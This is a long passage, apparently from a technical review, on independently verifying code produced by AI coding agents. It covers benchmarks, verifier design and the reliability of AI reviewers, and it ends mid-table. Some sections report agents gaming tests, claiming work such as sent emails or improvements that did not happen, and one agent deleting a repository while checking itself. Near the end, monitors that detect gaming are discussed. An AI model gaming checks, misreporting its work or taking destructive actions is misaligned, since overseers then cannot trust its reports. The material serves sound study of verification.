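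If each request independently had a 5 percent chance of failing, only 36 percent of 20-request chains would have no failures, and later repairs raise the number that end well. The drop from 95 to 51 percent therefore doesn't prove that agents get worse as they build on their own work. But a 95 percent success rate per request is still too low for a loop that runs unattended for 20 requests.

A team can also use the formula to set a target. To have a 90 percent chance of 20 clean changes in a row, the loop can let through only about one bad change in 200. The builder can fail more often than that, as long as the checks reject enough of its bad changes.

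#### Verified and unverified code

The researchers tested whether agents' code makes later changes harder by giving models the same next request on two versions of a program. Developers had written the earlier changes in one version. In the other, the agent had written them, retrying until each one passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, success averaged one point lower on the agent-written version, with individual models ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

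This is good evidence that verified agent code is nearly as easy to build on as human code, at least for the model that wrote it. But for each model, between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects dropped out because the agent never produced a run of earlier changes that all passed, so the comparison covers only the projects that suited the agent best.

Uncaught mistakes did much more harm in a separate test, where the agent continued from a program that contained one. The researchers counted only failures of the new request's own tests, to avoid counting the old mistake twice. Because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, they also gave three of the models the same requests on the developers' code for comparison.

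| Model | Next request fails on the developers' code | Next request fails after an uncaught mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be chance, but the other two differences are too large for that. Overall, a request failed roughly twice as often when it followed an uncaught mistake. Once an agent had repaired the mistake after an outside warning, it did about as well on the next request as it would have on clean code.

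The agents' own tests couldn't replace that outside check. The agents ran tests before 97 percent of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for all submissions. Review by another model was not a reliable substitute either.

#### What the benchmark leaves uncertain

A well-run loop should do better than 51 percent, because its builder can see most of the old tests. BOBA-Bench kept the tests for earlier requests hidden. The researchers made them visible in a related experiment, which did not run the full chains, and the two models with comparable results completed 4 to 5 percentage points more of their next requests. That gain is large relative to a failure rate of about 5 to 10 percent, though some of it may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed.

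Faulty tests or descriptions in the benchmark also cause some of the failures. A model examined all 4,787 failed requests and flagged a possible fault of this kind in about a third of them. A second model reran those cases, along with others the first had left unexplained, and confirmed 795, about 17 percent of all failures. Removing 17 percent of the failures from a model with a 5 percent failure rate would raise its chance of 20 clean requests from 36 to about 43 percent. This correction is uncertain because no person checked the labels, and two models in an earlier trial chose the same label only 55 percent of the time.

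The projects are all in Python and are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start. A change can break more things in a larger program, but larger programs often have better tests too, so it isn't obvious whether the results would be better or worse.

*Multi-step SWE*, the other benchmark in which agents extend their own programs, supports the general result with much bigger requests. Zeng and colleagues gave agents two to four hours for each step, and most of their graders retested earlier behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 did best but completed every step in only 18.5 percent of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks went unsolved by any model. Tasks average about eight steps, so a model that passed each step 82 percent of the time would get the same result. The 18.5 percent figure doesn't separate steps that were too difficult from steps where the agent broke earlier work.

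### Keeping a test from every accepted fix

BOBA-Bench strongly supports the ratchet rule, under which the tests for an accepted fix stay in the suite. The researchers found 1,251 cases in which a change broke an existing test. In 1,111 of them, the broken test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, although such tests made up only about two-fifths of the suite on average. In another 126, the change broke only tests that the project had before the chain began. The next request often touches recent features, so a loop that discarded its new tests after each fix would lose the tests it needs most.

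Even a sensible agent can cause this kind of damage. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol had to change some decorators, which are pieces of Python code that add behaviour to a function. It searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve and found that the decorators were new, so it concluded that nobody depended on the old design and replaced it. The agent had added those decorators itself, in an earlier request that it could no longer remember. Its new version then failed two of the tests for that request. If those tests had been in the project, the agent could have found them before it started.

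In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) followed a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote over several weeks, along with its accumulated suite of 1,467 tests. In 14.3 percent of the cases where Claude generated code, the tests caught a real error before it entered the project's history. The saved versions alone don't show these errors.

The figure covers one program and one user, who gave Claude 678 instructions. It also counts only the errors that the tests caught, so the share they missed is unknown. It still shows that tests written by an agent can keep catching that agent's mistakes, even though they are a poor way to judge whether a new feature is finished.

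### Decay that passing tests do not show

A program can keep passing its tests while becoming harder to change. The builder might handle each new kind of invoice by adding another branch to one huge function, or by copying the tax code and altering a line. Every total would still be right, but whoever next changed the tax rule would have to edit every copy.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured this kind of decay. Fifteen models worked through 36 problems with a total of 196 stages, each time extending their own earlier code. The instructions specified only what the program should do, so the agents had to decide how to organise it. The researchers then calculated two scores:

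- *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code.
- *Erosion* is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions.

To calculate erosion, they gave each function a mass equal to its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose the invoicing program has one function with 12 paths and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 12 × 10 = 120. Four smaller functions have 3 paths and 16 lines each, so each has a mass of 3 × 4 = 12. The total mass is 168, so erosion is 120/168, or 71 percent.

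Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with nearly identical code for each of seven options. Erosion also rose in 53 percent of the 473 human-maintained projects the researchers examined. The agents' code averaged 68 percent erosion and 44 percent verbosity, compared with 34 and 19 percent in the human projects.

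The comparison with human code is rough. The agents wrote small programs from scratch under changing instructions, while many of the human projects were large and well established. The threshold of ten paths is also abrupt, since a function with ten adds nothing to erosion and one with eleven counts in full. The rise within the agents' own runs is more convincing, because each program is compared with its own earlier versions.

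Asking for better code helped at the start but usually didn't stop the decline. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49 to 21 percent and its verbosity from 32 to 21 percent, but both still tended to rise from stage to stage. It also passed every test in fewer stages with the prompt (9.2 percent) than without it (14.8 percent). Only GPT-5.4's code became cleaner over the course of a problem when given this prompt.

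It is less clear how much the decay matters to a loop. Orlanski and colleagues did not test whether the more eroded programs were the ones that failed later. Even the best model passed every test at only 14.8 percent of stages, so most of the decay they measured was in programs that also had ordinary faults. In BOBA-Bench, verified agent code remained nearly as easy to build on as human code, with no steady decline after 4, 9 or 14 requests. The two results are compatible if untidy code takes more than 14 requests to cause failures, or if it is harder for people to work with than for agents, but neither study ran long enough to show whether either is true.

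For now, it makes sense to record erosion and verbosity in the baseline as advisory criteria. If they keep rising over several accepted changes, the loop can open a separate job to reorganise the code without changing what it does. Every existing test is then a pass-to-pass test, and the old and new versions should produce identical output on a large set of invoices.

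## Running an independent verification

A change can pass the builder's tests, break no old ones and still be wrong. Before accepting it, the loop needs evidence produced without the builder's involvement. Sion and April, who proposed the Verification Contract, developed a procedure for gathering that evidence and tested most of the procedure in an experiment.

### Why the builder's passing tests are weak evidence

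One reason is that the builder was trying to pass the tests, and a program can pass them without following the specification, as the fix that always rounds up does.

The code and the tests can be based on the same misreading. Suppose the builder takes "subtotal" to mean the price before discounts. It writes code that taxes the full price and a test that expects tax on the full price. The test passes, but customers with discounts pay too much tax.

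In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks. They then had the models write tests, either in the same conversation after the faulty program or in a new conversation with only the task description. Tests from the same conversation caught about 14 percent of the faults, compared with about 25 percent for tests written from the description alone.

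Both kinds of test ran 95 to 99 percent of the programs' lines, so a coverage report would not have shown the difference. The tests written from the description also didn't trigger the faulty behaviour more often. Most likely, the tests written after the code more often expected the wrong answer. Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to detect and used mostly small models, so a good verifier should catch more than 25 percent of faults.

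Finally, the builder writes tests only for the cases it identified, which is a weakness even if the code is correct. Suppose the new tax calculation handles credit notes properly, but the builder never wrote a test for them. If a later change breaks credit notes, the builder's tests will still pass.

### What makes a verifier independent

Sion and April adapt their idea of independence from IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying critical systems. A verifier can be independent of the builder in four respects:

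- *Context:* it has none of the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests.
- *Model:* it runs on a different model.
- *Management:* something other than the builder's own loop starts it, sets its instructions and stops it.
- *Incentive:* nothing rewards it when the builder's work passes.

Many setups have only some of these. Claude Code's verifier subagent has a fresh context, but the builder's session starts it, so a builder could ask it to check only the printed total, not the emails. A CI job that starts the verifier with fixed instructions removes that risk. Incentive is easier to overlook. A team that keeps adjusting its verifier's instructions until more changes merge is rewarding it for approving the builder's work.

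Using a different model for verification helps less than one might expect, because models tend to fail on the same things. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) took 48 programs that various agents and models had written from one specification and ran them all on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake of using the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

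Having three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting one very bad program. But the trios that still failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, so voting did not remove the shared mistake. Several verifiers that work out expected results from the same difficult sentence could likewise agree on a wrong answer.

Even an independent verifier can't check code against a requirement it doesn't have. Zietsman (2026) planted five errors in small programs and gave the programs to four reviewing models without a specification. One program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude approved it in all five runs and stated the swapped figures as the official rule, while Gemini caught the error every time. All four models missed an error in a rule about medical diagnosis codes. The detection rates mean little with so few planted errors,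 but a written rule would have given every reviewer something to check against.

The same problem occurred in real invoicing software. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi, 2026) describes a system in which one agent builds from a written contract while another writes tests from the same contract without seeing the code. Across 17 features, it caught five bugs or gaps before merging. A payments feature passed all its tests on the second attempt, but two errors were found later. The final invoice didn't subtract deposits customers had paid outside the payment service, and it handled discounts incorrectly. The contract covered neither case, so the builder left them out and the tests didn't check them.

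### The two-phase procedure

#### Tests from the specification

In Sion and April's procedure, the verifier starts with the specification, the approved contract and the program's public interface (the commands or functions that outsiders can call). It doesn't see the code behind them. For each guarantee, it writes examples, properties, and sequences of actions that the program must refuse, such as crediting the same invoice twice.

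The expected results have to come from the specification. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) has a good rule for cases where the verifier can run the old program: that program's behaviour can supply expected results for tests of what must stay the same, but never for tests of new behaviour.

For the tax rule, the verifier might write a property test that generates invoices of up to ten lines, and work out a few totals by hand. It might also send invoices to a test mailbox and compare the emailed totals with the printed ones. When it reaches the $1.05 invoice, it records the half-cent question for the accountant instead of choosing an answer. The loop then freezes these tests so that the verifier can't adjust them to fit the code.

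Tests written before a solution exists tend to be too strict. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote verifiers this way, and on one set of command-line tasks, those from the paper's own system accepted only 45 percent of the known correct solutions. The system's instructions tell the agent to use the loosest check that still separates right from wrong, such as checking an error's type but not its exact wording. Removing these and the other writing rules lowered agreement with the official verdicts on a set of customer-service tasks from 0.79 to 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

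#### Tests from the code

The verifier can now read the code but not edit it. It may add tests but must leave the frozen ones unchanged. It generates mutants of the code and writes tests to catch those that survive. It also tries values on either side of any limit it finds, and adds properties for behaviour the specification leaves implicit, such as error handling.

Suppose the builder's code processes an invoice in pages of 12 lines and rounds the tax on each page. The specification doesn't mention pages, so the verifier had no reason to try a 13-line invoice. After seeing the number 12 in the code, it tries 13 lines of $1.02. The tax on the $13.26 total should be $1.33, but the program charges $1.22 for the first page and $0.10 for the second, which is a cent too little.

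Verification should run on a frozen copy of the change. *WebAnything* (2026), a system for building test websites, freezes each candidate before verification so that every finding refers to the version the verifier inspected. Using a copy also protects the original from damage during testing. In an experiment reported in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent checking its own work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. The deletion removed a script needed for deployment, and the agent failed a task it had passed when it wasn't told to check its work.

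#### Only counterexamples go back

The verifier tells the builder which guarantee the program broke, on what input, and what the program did. In this case, the message could be "Thirteen lines of $1.02 total $14.58, but the tax rule requires $14.59." It doesn't send the test, the property or a suggested fix. If the builder saw the verifier's tests, it would start writing code to pass them.

After each repair, the loop reruns all the frozen tests on the new version, for a limited number of rounds. The property test generates new invoices each time, which guards against a repair that special-cases an invoice with 13 lines of $1.02. The generated invoices should now include long ones.

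A failing test doesn't always mean that the program is wrong. Sengupta and colleagues and *TestSuiteBench* both sort failures by cause before anyone acts on them, and their categories can be combined:

| Why the test failed | What the loop does |
|---|---|
| The program breaks a clear requirement | Sends the builder a counterexample |
| The test demands something the specification doesn't require | Discards the test |
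| The specification is silent, ambiguous or contradictory | Asks a person, and doesn't make the builder try again |
| The test crashed or never reached the program | Repairs the test or its setup, and lists the requirement as not verified until the test runs |

#### The verification report

The verifier reports on each requirement separately, as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified. It also lists the evidence and what that evidence doesn't cover. After the first round on the invoicing program, part of the report might read:

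| Requirement | Status | Evidence | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every total follows the tax rule | Violated | 13 lines of $1.02 total $14.58, should be $14.59 | Exact half cents, until the accountant decides |
| Every total that was right stays right | Partly verified | All 200 old tests pass; every stored total that was right is unchanged | No stored invoice has more than 12 lines |
| Emailed and printed totals match | Verified | 300 invoices sent to a test mailbox; tests killed every mutant of the email code | The live mail system |
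| The monthly tax report is right | Not verified | None | The test copy has no month-end data |

The recommendation would be to send the change back. There is no overall score because Sion and April know of no sound way to combine such different kinds of evidence. The "not verified" row may be the most useful to whoever approves the release, since a list of passing tests would have left out the tax report. In Sion and April's design, a person makes that decision, but their experiment produced no reports, so whether a report like this leads to better decisions is untested.

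### What Sion and April found

The researchers used three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room booking, and one for equipment loans. They wrote the first themselves, and models from Mistral and Qwen wrote the other two. The services had 46 planted faults in total. Each was a single edit to a correct program, which the visible tests missed but a set of hidden tests caught.

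Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. Verifiers in fresh contexts then wrote their own, and Sion and April ran every set of tests on the faulty programs. They didn't count a detection if the test also failed on the correct program.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Tests with a wrong expected result | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | None |
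| Verifier with the specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,000 |
| Verifier with the specification and the code | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,000 |
| Verifier using both phases in turn | 95.4% | 0.7% | 126,000 |
| The same two phases with GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 2.3% | 70,000 |

(Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, and users usually pay by the token.)

Sion and April registered two comparisons before the main runs. In the one between the two-phase verifier and the builder, the verifier detected 11 faults more often, the builder detected one more often, and they tied on the other 34 (p = 0.006). The faults that made the difference involved behaviour that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. For example, a key that prevents duplicate payments had to belong to the user, not to a single login session. Two faults tied such keys, or markers for the next page of results,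 to a session. The builder's tests never caught these faults, while the verifier caught them in 6 of 10 chances.

The benefit varied by service. On the loans service, the builder and the three verifiers that used the same model all caught 14 of the 15 faults in every run, so there was little room for a difference. On the two services that other models had written, the verifier did better than the builder on seven faults, all of them in room booking.

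Every program the builder wrote was correct, which limits what the study can show. The study found no gaming or shared misreading, and it doesn't show how often a verifier would stop a faulty change. It does provide evidence that the builder tests only what it thought of, and it shows that the verifier's tests are better to keep for later rounds, when another change may break something that works today.

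It also gives only weak support for hiding the code at first. A verifier that read both the specification and the code from the start detected slightly more faults than one that saw only the specification. But the code it read was correct, so it couldn't mislead the verifier. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the code was faulty, and all five models were worse at detecting faults when given the code along with the description. Since it isn't known in advance whether the code is correct, writing the specification tests first is safer, and it is also the order in which verifiers noticed open questions.

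The other registered comparison replaced the verifier's model with GPT-5.5. The verifier that used the builder's own model detected 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did, and GPT-5.5 detected no fault more often (p = 0.0005). The comparison covered only one pair of models, so one may be better at testing, and GPT-5.5 used little more than half as many tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that using a different model is useless.

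#### Wrong tests and blocked programs

Only 0.7 to 2.3 percent of the verifiers' tests had the wrong expected result. But if a gate required every test to pass, the two-phase verifier's wrong tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

The number was originally 14 of 15 because of a bug in Sion and April's test runner. It called every test without arguments, so tests written in a common Python style crashed on every program, including the correct one. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed invalid. One builder noticed, replied that the failures came from the verifier's functions, and did not change its program. No program became incorrect because of a bad counterexample. The bug is a good reason to let the builder dispute a counterexample, and to run every verifier test on a program known to work, if there is one.

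### Does a verifier improve the finished program?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this more directly, because their builders often failed. They compared 17 ways of checking work, using seven models as builders and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. In four of the designs, a separate reviewing agent in a fresh context ran its own checks and returned its findings, but was not allowed to edit the work. In three others, the loop rejected the builder's first attempt to finish and prompted it to keep working.

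| Design | Gain on command-line tasks | Cost | Gain on repair tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewer | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 13 to 25% more | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 0 to 4% more |
| Builder told to continue | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 60 to 76% more | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 48 to 56% more |

On repair tasks the gains were similar, but the separate reviewer was much cheaper. In one example, a builder wrote a search pattern for log files and tested it successfully, but had assumed that the date always came after the network address. The reviewer tried a line with the date first, the pattern missed it, and the builder corrected the mistake.

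This is the best evidence that a separate verifier is worth its cost, though it doesn't isolate the reason. The reviewer was always the same inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus, so most builders had their work checked by a different model as well as in a fresh context. Withholding the builder's full record of its work from the reviewer made no consistent difference. Gains on the command-line tasks were larger when the reviewer also saw the record (8.4 and 9.5 points, against 5.9 and 6.9 without it), but results on the repair tasks were mixed. Leaving the record out made the review cheaper.

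### Looking at what happened, not at what the builder says

What a verifier can observe may matter more than how capable it is. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit the pages of a web app to get more people to sign up. After each change, a simulation of users that the agent couldn't reach counted the sign-ups. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding which changes to keep:

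| Basis for keeping a change | Kept changes that reduced sign-ups | Final sign-ups (33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the files and the diff | 44% | 87 |
| The sign-up count | 0%, by definition | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement after all 54 changes, but 56 percent were not improvements. The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected 38 percent of the changes that helped. It still approved some that did not help, such as a tidier page with a list of benefits, after which sign-ups fell by 23.

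Park and Choi then changed the goal to something visible in the files, such as a form with an email field. The same model now made no false acceptances, while relying on the agent's claim still let through 50 percent. The model did better because the files now showed whether the goal had been met.

This was a pilot with three runs of six changes for each method, and the size of the gap depends on the simulation's design. The sign-up count was also flawed because it rewarded the agent for removing email verification, which may have added only unverified accounts.

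Anyone can check the tax rule, like the visible goal, by running the program and looking at the total. To check that the customer receives the right invoice, the verifier has to open the test mailbox, because the builder can write "email sent" without sending anything. *Veritas* makes it a general rule that a system's recorded state overrides an agent's account of it. One verifier written without this rule accepted a customer-service agent's work because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database had no record of an identity check. If no available evidence can show whether a requirement holds, the verifier should report it as unchecked.

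### Should the verifier make the repair?

By the time the verifier has found the page-rounding fault, it has read the code and identified the line to change. If it sends back only a counterexample, the builder has to find the cause again, which takes time and may fail. In one run of the experiment by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the reviewer confirmed that a program didn't clean up properly after a cancelled job, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the builder finished the repair.

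Sion and April forbid the verifier from making repairs because it would become a second builder, with the same interest in seeing its code pass. Its earlier findings would also describe a version that no longer exists. If it misread the tax rule, it could write that mistake into the program, and its own tests would pass. Neither experiment let a verifier make repairs, so the rule is based on these arguments, not on a measured difference.

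To save time, a team can let the verifier repair a fault, as long as the loop then treats that verifier as the builder. The loop runs the frozen tests again, and another verifier checks the result in a fresh context. For a one-line correction, this second verification may take longer than sending the counterexample back to the original builder.

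## How far to trust a verifier's verdict

Verifiers make mistakes, so a verifier's acceptance makes a change more likely to be correct but doesn't prove that it is. How much more likely depends on how often the builder is right, how often the verifier accepts incorrect changes, and how often it rejects correct ones.

### What an acceptance is worth

Let *p* be the share of changes reaching the verifier that are correct, *s* the chance that it accepts a correct change, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted changes that are correct is

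P(correct given accepted) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 400 changes reach the verifier and 300 of them are correct, so *p* is 0.75. That is a reasonable figure for a builder working alone, since models completed 66 to 84 percent of the requests within the chains of *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. If *s* is 0.95, the verifier accepts 285 of the 300 correct changes. If *f* is 0.85, it also accepts 85 of the 100 wrong ones, so 77 percent of the 370 accepted changes are correct, only two percentage points more than before verification. If *f* is 0.20, it accepts only 20 wrong changes, and 93 percent of the accepted changes are correct.

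The weak verifier's rejections are no more informative. It rejects 15 wrong changes and 15 correct ones, so half of its rejections make the builder repair something that works. The better verifier also rejects 15 correct changes, but it rejects 80 wrong ones.

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a change is correct by *s*/*f*. The odds start at 3 to 1, and the weak verifier multiplies them by 1.12 and the better one by 4.75. The ratio is exactly 1 for a verifier that accepts everything or decides by coin toss. A team that reports only how rarely its verifier blocks good work leaves out *f*, the more important number.

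A good builder can also make a poor verifier look reliable. If 90 percent of changes are already correct when they arrive, 91 percent of the weak verifier's acceptances will be correct, almost as high a share as the better verifier had with the weaker builder. The formula covers only one verdict per change, and a builder that can keep trying has more chances to get a wrong change accepted.

### How often reviewing agents accept wrong code

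An *f* of 0.85 is typical of several current models when they review finished code without a trusted set of tests. In BOBA-Bench, ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong but had been submitted as finished by an agent. BOBA-Bench paired each of these with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model, and removed anything that identified the author.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Correct share of accepted changes, if 75% arrive correct |
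|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 76% |

The last column applies the formula to the measured rates. Seven lenient models, including all four from Anthropic, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations. Three strict models, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. Acceptance by either group is almost no evidence that a change is correct. Even with the best reviewer, 78 percent of accepted changes are correct, compared with 75 percent of all changes before review.

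GPT-6 Astra rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 8.6 percent of pairs. Its other rates imply that it gave both versions the same verdict in about five out of six pairs. The request seems to have influenced its verdict more than the code did.

These reviewers could run the code, and in 94 to 98 percent of reviews they ran tests of their own, but this made little difference. A reviewer's tests failed on the wrong version and passed on the correct one in only 2 to 13 percent of pairs. The reviewer had to work out the expected results from the same description the builder had read, and often got them wrong. When four models wrote tests from the description alone, only 30 to 56 percent of their test suites passed on the developers' correct code.

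Models were also more lenient when reviewing their own code, even when they weren't told who wrote it. The three OpenAI models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91 percent of its own and 75 percent of the others'. That is a reason to use a different model as the reviewer, though models were also stricter with other models' correct code.

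Some of the implementations counted as wrong may have been acceptable, because about 17 percent of the benchmark's failures came from faulty tests or descriptions. If the same share of these implementations were acceptable and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted all of them, it would still have accepted about 72 percent of the truly wrong ones.

#### Paying for a more careful review

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much work they do before answering. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this setting on 90 patches that agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but a stricter set of tests, followed by a check of every label, showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Each AI reviewer had the bug report, the program and the patch, and could run code, but had no internet access and could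 not see the scoring tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct rejected, of 35 (low, medium, high) | Average cost of a high-effort review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2, 2, 2 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2, 3, 3 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2, 7, 4 | $0.008 |

At higher effort, the models caught more wrong patches, and Opus and Sonnet rarely rejected more correct ones. For Opus, nearly all the benefit came between low and medium effort, where each additional wrong patch caught cost 41 cents, compared with $2.30 between medium and high. For the smaller models, high effort was clearly better than medium. At Opus's high-effort rates, the share of accepted changes that are correct would rise from 75 to 86 percent. This is much better than the result in BOBA-Bench, but one accepted change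 in seven would still be wrong.

The true rates may be better than this. A model later reviewed the 55 wrong patches and flagged 32 for which the bug report might not require what the failing test checked. Without those 32, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the remaining 23, or 35 percent. With so few patches left, Shen and colleagues could no longer show that high effort beat low effort for any of the three models.

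Across all the settings, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their written feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong. The prompt told them to reject only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so they had to decide which defects mattered. A list of specific guarantees would leave less to their judgment. A loop can also run another test whenever an accepting review raises a concrete concern. If a reviewer passes the rounding fix but mentions that long invoices might round differently, the loop can try a 13-line invoice in seconds.

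Memorization is another reason to expect different rates on private software. Opus could reproduce many of Django's official fixes from memory, and it accepted wrong patches more often on bugs whose fix it fully remembered (57 percent at high effort, against 31 percent for fixes it partly remembered). It may have been comparing patches with the fix it remembered instead of checking them against the bug report. Those bugs may also be harder to review.

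### What a second verifier adds

In the example with 400 changes, the better verifier accepted 285 correct changes and 20 wrong ones. Suppose a second verifier with the same *s* and *f* checks those 305, and the loop requires both to accept. If their errors are independent, the second accepts about 271 of the correct changes and 4 of the wrong ones, which raises the correct share of accepted changes from 93 to about 98.5 percent. If the two make exactly the same mistakes, the second accepts all 305 and the share stays at 93 percent.

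The second verifier's value therefore depends mainly on how often it accepts wrong changes that the first has already accepted. If that rate is 60 percent instead of 20, 12 wrong changes survive and the share of accepted changes that are correct reaches only 96 percent. The second verifier would have rejected 14 correct changes to stop 8 wrong ones.

As Sion and April recount, Knight and Leveson (1986) showed experimentally that independently written programs still fail in correlated ways. Models used as reviewers also share much of their training data, which is another reason to expect them to miss the same errors.

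Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured the overlap between two reviewing models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces of work (ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and 150 errors were then planted in them. In one run, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64:

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
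| Claude found it | 35 | 21 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 |

GPT-5.4 missed 38 percent of the errors that Claude had found and 69 percent of those that Claude had missed. Adding a second model helped, but both models missed the same 65 errors, compared with the roughly 54 expected from multiplying their miss rates as if they erred independently.

The mixed pair found 56.7 percent of the errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by Claude, but this may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer rather than because the pair was diverse. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52 percent on the pieces where every review had worked, and the mixed pair's lead over them could be chance. On the code alone, though, Claude scored slightly better than GPT-5.4. Reviewer quality may also explain why the second provider's model added no detection in Sion and April's experiment, since it may have been the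 worse reviewer. Song matched findings to errors automatically, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The choice of run also mattered a great deal, since Claude found only 37 and 29 errors in its other two runs.

#### Reviewers who argue

If two reviewers tend to miss the same things, a team could have one challenge the other's findings. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, compared several arrangements on 105 programming puzzles, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role:

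| Arrangement | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No review | 77% |
| The builder criticises its own code | 77% |
| One separate reviewer | 77% |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% |
| Three reviewers, and a fourth agent that combines their views | 82% |
| One reviewer, and a critic that challenges the review | 87% |

Adding one or two plain reviewers didn't help. Adding a reviewer and a critic worked best, and the builder solved about ten more puzzles than it did alone. But it could also keep revising its code until they found no flaws, whereas with plain reviewers it revised only once. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the argument from the benefit of the extra revisions.

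Arguing can also suppress a correct finding. When the same pair reviewed 100 real pull requests, they matched the human reviewers' comments less well than a single reviewer did. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus*. They then required the critic to label each disagreement as backed by code or as a concern, and the reviewer to answer each concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted it. With that rule, the pair scored highest of the methods tested, but the test used the same 100 pull requests in which the problem was found, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

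On 500 real repair tasks, the pair raised the success rate from 71.6 to 75.2 percent and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Sometimes it made a patch worse. On one Astropy task, the reviewer brought up the case of a user calling a certain function separately. The critic did not flag this as outside the request, the builder added code for it, and the patch failed tests that a simpler fix had passed.

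It's probably better for a loop to settle disagreements between verifiers with evidence than with votes or further discussion. If verifiers disagree about whether a 13-line invoice comes out wrong, the loop can run the invoice and check the total against the tax rule.

### Why some reviewers do much better

Two other studies report far better results from models that only read code. In the first, *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored a program and wrote a checklist for a particular bug before any patch was scored. The items covered whether a patch edits the right files, meets the stated requirements, avoids shortcuts and is likely to run. A second model then marked each patch against the checklist without running anything.

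Its scores had a *ROC-AUC* of 0.886 against the benchmark's tests. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a reviewer that only accepts or rejects, the equivalent figure is the average of *s* and 1 − *f*. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 0.74 at high effort on the Django patches and 0.58 in BOBA-Bench.

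The second study tested *monitors*, models that read the record of a builder's work and look for gaming. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read runs that had passed their impossible tests. All of these runs involved gaming. The monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of them on the self-contained puzzles. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet caught 42 to 50 percent and Opus 57 to 65 percent. Both are 2025 models. The study doesn't establish a firm false-alarm rate, because most of the flagged runs on ordinary tasks that the researchers inspected also turned out to involve gaming.

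The results are easier to reconcile once we look at what each reviewer had to work with and what kind of wrong code it faced:

| Study | What the reviewer had | What the wrong changes were like | Result |
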